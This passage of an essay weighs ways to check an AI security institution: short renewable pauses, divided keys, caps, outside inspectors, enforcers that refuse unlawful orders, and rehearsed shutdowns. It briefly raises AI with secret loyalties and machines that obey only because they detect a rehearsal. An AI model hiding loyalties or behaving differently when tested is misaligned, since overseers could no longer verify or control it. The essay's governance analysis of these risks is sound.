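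The study also does not show that the emergencies caused the decline, since riots, wars and coup attempts can cause both. Peltz, in *The abuse of emergency provisions*, finds that emergencies declared over man-made crises are associated with democratic decline, but those declared over natural disasters are not. He also finds less abuse where courts and the opposition can supervise the government and where the emergency rules are well designed. Emergency powers over dangerous AI would belong with the man-made crises, because people would be the threat, and a leader could exaggerate what they were doing far more easily than the height of a flood.

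Governments also break the rules for declaring emergencies. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali classify 115 of 853 declarations (about 13%) as unlawful. Autocracies were more likely to break the rules, and political turmoil was more likely than a natural disaster to lead to an unlawful declaration. Among emergencies over domestic events, countries whose parliaments had two chambers broke the rules more often than countries with one, which suggests that an additional check doesn't always make abuse less likely. One possible explanation is that leaders ignore the lawful route when they find it too slow. If so, a security institution needs a lawful way to act quickly, or its director will have an excuse to act unlawfully.

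### A pause of one month

In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) sees a benefit in granting powers for short, renewable periods. He suggests that when AI begins to speed up its own development very rapidly, the leading country could pause work on the most advanced systems for one month. Its leaders might then extend the pause by another month, and perhaps a few more. A month is much easier to agree to than several decades, and the leaders would make each decision with the latest information and better advice from AI. MacAskill imagines a similar approach for a worldwide constitutional convention, which could spend a month writing a constitution that lasts only a year.

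Jacob Watts, a commenter on the post, objected that a series of ever longer conventions would mean a world "gradually locked in for larger and larger stretches of time". He added that leaders who entrench themselves keep the same motives as their power grows, whereas people who pause to think may change their minds, so it isn't obvious why they would keep extending the pause. Another commenter worried that people who want AI to advance quickly might see the first month as the start of an indefinite ban and refuse even a month.

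Watts's objection to the lengthening terms seems right. Suppose each renewal has a 5% chance of failing. A pause renewed every year then has about an 8% chance of lasting fifty years. If the first term is one month and each later term is twice as long as the last, the pause needs only nine renewals to reach year fifty, and the chance rises to 63%. The early terms feel cautious, but most of the fifty years falls in the last one or two terms, with no renewal vote until each term ends. Capping the length of each term would prevent this.

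A monthly vote on renewal could still become automatic. U.S. presidents have renewed the emergency over Iranian property every year for more than four decades.

It also matters whether the people who vote on a renewal gain power from it. If the leading country stops its own work along with everyone else's, another month of the halt gives its government little extra power. If it halts its rivals and secretly carries on, every extension increases its lead, and eventually no one may be able to make it stop.

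### Control divided among several bodies

Rivals may be able to stop a standing institution if they already share control of it. For example, five governments could each hold a digital key to the institution's weapons, so that the weapons worked only when enough of them agreed. Requiring more keys makes abuse less likely but also blocks more justified actions. Suppose each government, deciding independently, has a 20% chance of supporting an abuse and a 90% chance of supporting a justified action. If three keys are required, the governments would approve an abuse about 6% of the time and a justified action about 99% of the time. If all five are required, those figures fall to about 0.03% and 59%.

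| Keys required | Chance that an abuse goes ahead | Chance that a justified action goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 99% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 92% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 59% |

Requiring four of the five keys looks like a good compromise, and requiring all five would paralyse the institution. But governments don't decide independently, and five that had worked together for twenty years might find it easy to agree on an abuse that benefited them all at other countries' expense.

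Closing the institution needs a different rule from using it. If all five governments have to agree to close it, one that likes it can keep it open forever, but if all five have to agree to renew it, one can remove everyone's protection. In 2015 the UN Security Council set up a team to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria, and the team blamed the Syrian government for several attacks. In November 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the team's renewal, and it had to shut down while the danger of chemical attacks continued.

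Renewal by majority vote, with no vetoes, avoids both problems, but powerful states rarely accept a body that others can direct against them. They might accept a narrower rule under which only the state being investigated loses its vote, but that would have left Russia its vote, because it was protecting an ally.

### A cap on what the institution can do

A body with no force of its own is much easier to remove. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has inspected chemical plants and weapons stores since 1997. Its inspectors watched member states destroy about 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons. The United States was the last to finish, in 2023. The organisation has no soldiers and depends on its members for money and access.

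Those members have shown that they can remove the organization's head. In 2002 the United States wanted the first director-general, José Bustani, to leave before his term ended, and the members voted him out by 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him compensation, but he did not return to the job. If anything, the director was too easy to remove, because a powerful member can also use this process against an inspector whose findings it dislikes.

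The cap is weakest when a state cheats. Syria joined the OPCW in 2013 and gave up 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW inspectors later concluded that the Syrian air force had kept using chemical weapons, and in 2021 the members responded by suspending Syria's voting rights. An equally mild response would not stop a government about to build an uncontrollable AI. Members can also demand a surprise inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but none did in the organisation's first 25 years.

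A cap can also loosen over time. When Congress renewed Section 702 in 2024, it banned one disputed method of collection outright and tightened the rules on searches. But it also added drug trafficking to the purposes of the surveillance and widened the range of businesses the government can order to help. The supporters of each change probably had good reasons. A security institution might grow in the same way, with each renewal slightly broadening the definition of dangerous AI.

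Physical caps are harder to loosen quietly than legal ones. If the institution owns no drones, a director who wants to use force against a parliament must first acquire some, and other people may notice. A cap on the institution's own AI would have a similar effect, but it would be risky if criminals or hostile states had better AI.

### Inspectors from outside

Outside inspection is supposed to expose misuse while someone can still stop it. The FBI's use of data collected under Section 702 suggests that supervision and publicity can change behaviour. Its agents searched the data for Americans' communications 119,383 times in 2022, 5,518 times in 2024 and 7,413 times in 2025. Critics had complained for years about improper searches, and in 2024 Congress wrote the bureau's internal approval procedures into law and required more reporting.

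But these are the FBI's own figures, and outsiders depend heavily on what the agencies choose to reveal. Only the government appears in the surveillance court, and only it can appeal. The chair of the Senate intelligence committee and its senior Democrat asked for the court's March 2026 order to be published within 15 days, but by late June nobody seemed to have published it. Earlier abuses stayed hidden for much longer. In the 1970s, a Senate committee found that the executive branch had long been spying on people inside the United States, without warrants, because of their political views.

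The protection also leaves out foreigners, and the agencies had an estimated 349,823 foreign targets in 2025. The warrant reformers want would apply to searches for Americans' communications, so foreigners' emails would remain as open to search as before. A worldwide AI security institution supervised by one country's courts would probably have the same gap, which is a strong reason to recruit inspectors from the countries it monitors.

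Unlike the FBI's auditors, those inspectors would need to find out whether the institution's AI had secret loyalties, and this may take an AI about as capable as the one under inspection. If the institution lends them its own, they are relying on the system they are supposed to inspect. If they have another, a second group controls very powerful AI, and somebody has to supervise that group as well.

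### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Human reluctance has stopped abuses that formal rules alone might not have. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Legislators got in anyway, some by climbing the fence, and voted within three hours to end martial law. The Constitutional Court later credited citizens who resisted and soldiers who carried out their orders half-heartedly. *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective*, an Israel Democracy Institute study of five countries including South Korea, generally finds that emergencies speed up the erosion of democracy.

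AI enforcers will carry out orders fully unless somebody builds them to hold back. Kolt discusses legal alignment, a field that tries to design AI systems that follow legal rules, principles and methods. An enforcer built this way could refuse to detain a legislator, or ignore a director whose term had ended. It would need a reliable way to learn what the courts had decided, because a director could otherwise feed it forged rulings.

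Governments may not want such machines. In 2026 Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

Courts have disagreed about the government's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a federal court in California found that a designation parallel to the Pentagon's, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. *Anthropic asks the full appeals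 court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the company made this request on 13 October. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

The dispute was about what a supplier would allow. But a supplier that can train a model to refuse unlawful orders has the kind of influence that the majority treated as a danger. The government also has reason to worry, because an unelected company that decides when an army's machines will work has a good deal of power over the army.

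It would help if a legislature wrote and published the grounds on which the machines refuse orders, so that these did not depend on a company's opinions. Outside inspectors could then test every model against the same list. Buying machines from several suppliers would make it harder for one engineer to remove the refusals from all of them at once. But a government determined to have obedient machines can change the law, choose a more accommodating supplier or train its own. Refusal therefore protects people much better against a director who goes beyond what the government wants than against the government itself.

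### A rehearsed way to close it

East Germans closed one of the world's most powerful security services without having planned how. In 1989 the Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, had its own armed regiment, about 91,000 full-time staff and nearly twice as many informers, in a country of some 16 million people.

That autumn, huge crowds demonstrated against the government. In November a new prime minister renamed the Stasi the Office for National Security. On 4 December people in Erfurt occupied its local headquarters after hearing that officers were destroying files, and people in other cities did the same. The government agreed to dissolve the office but wanted to create two successors. It dropped that plan in January 1990, and on 15 January demonstrators forced their way into the Berlin headquarters. Nearly all the staff had lost their jobs by the end of March.

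Stasi officers had enough weapons to resist. But the Stasi called itself the shield and sword of the ruling party, and by December 1989 the party was falling apart and nobody ordered the Stasi to fight. Soviet troops, who had crushed an uprising in 1953, stayed in their barracks. The guards at the gates also had to go on living in the same towns as the demonstrators. Hardly anyone outside the party thought closing the Stasi would put them in danger, particularly with a richer and freer German state next door.

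An AI security institution might have none of these weaknesses. Its machines could keep working without a party to inspire them, a worldwide institution would have no foreign patron to lose, and many people would be afraid to live without it.

Because the closure was improvised, officers had weeks to burn and shred files. The foreign intelligence branch got permission to dissolve itself and destroyed most of its records. In an AI security institution, the worry would be that staff could leave with copies of powerful models and lists of other people's weaknesses.

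A written procedure could settle such questions beforehand by specifying who takes over the monitoring, who holds the keys to the machines, which models the staff must delete and who watches them do it. It could also guarantee pensions, since officials who expect to lose everything have more reason to resist. Once a year the institution could switch off its machines in one region for a week and let the national police do the work. A smooth week would give people less reason to fear closure. If the machines failed to switch off, everyone would find out while there might still be time to act.

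Rehearsals can mislead. A director can choose a quiet region, or let something go slightly wrong to make the institution look indispensable. Machines might obey only because they detect that it is a rehearsal. It would be better if outsiders picked the date and place at short notice, although that would make the rehearsal week more dangerous if a hostile group learned of it.

### Limits on a group that plans to act once

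Several of these limits could also bind the people behind a decisive act, if they accepted them beforehand. Divided control is probably the most useful, because the group would need other governments' consent to use its AI a second time. An expiry date could rely on renewable certificates like those proposed for chips, but it would bind the group only if outsiders also controlled the hardware. If the group could change the date itself, it would be like a president who renews an emergency by notice.

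A cap fits the idea of a limited AI, but an AI that can find and destroy every advanced chip in the world can probably do much more. The builders could also train it to refuse all orders once the job was done. Other people would have to trust that the builders had done so, unless inspectors had examined the training.

A group could rehearse dismantling its computers, much as the institution could rehearse its own closure. These rehearsals might make a handover quicker and safer, but they wouldn't oblige anyone to carry one out.

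A coalition of governments that acts openly could adopt all six limits, but a secret group can't bring in inspectors or hand keys to rivals without risking discovery. The secret group can only adopt limits that it imposes on itself and can later remove, and these don't count as checks by Pettit's standard.
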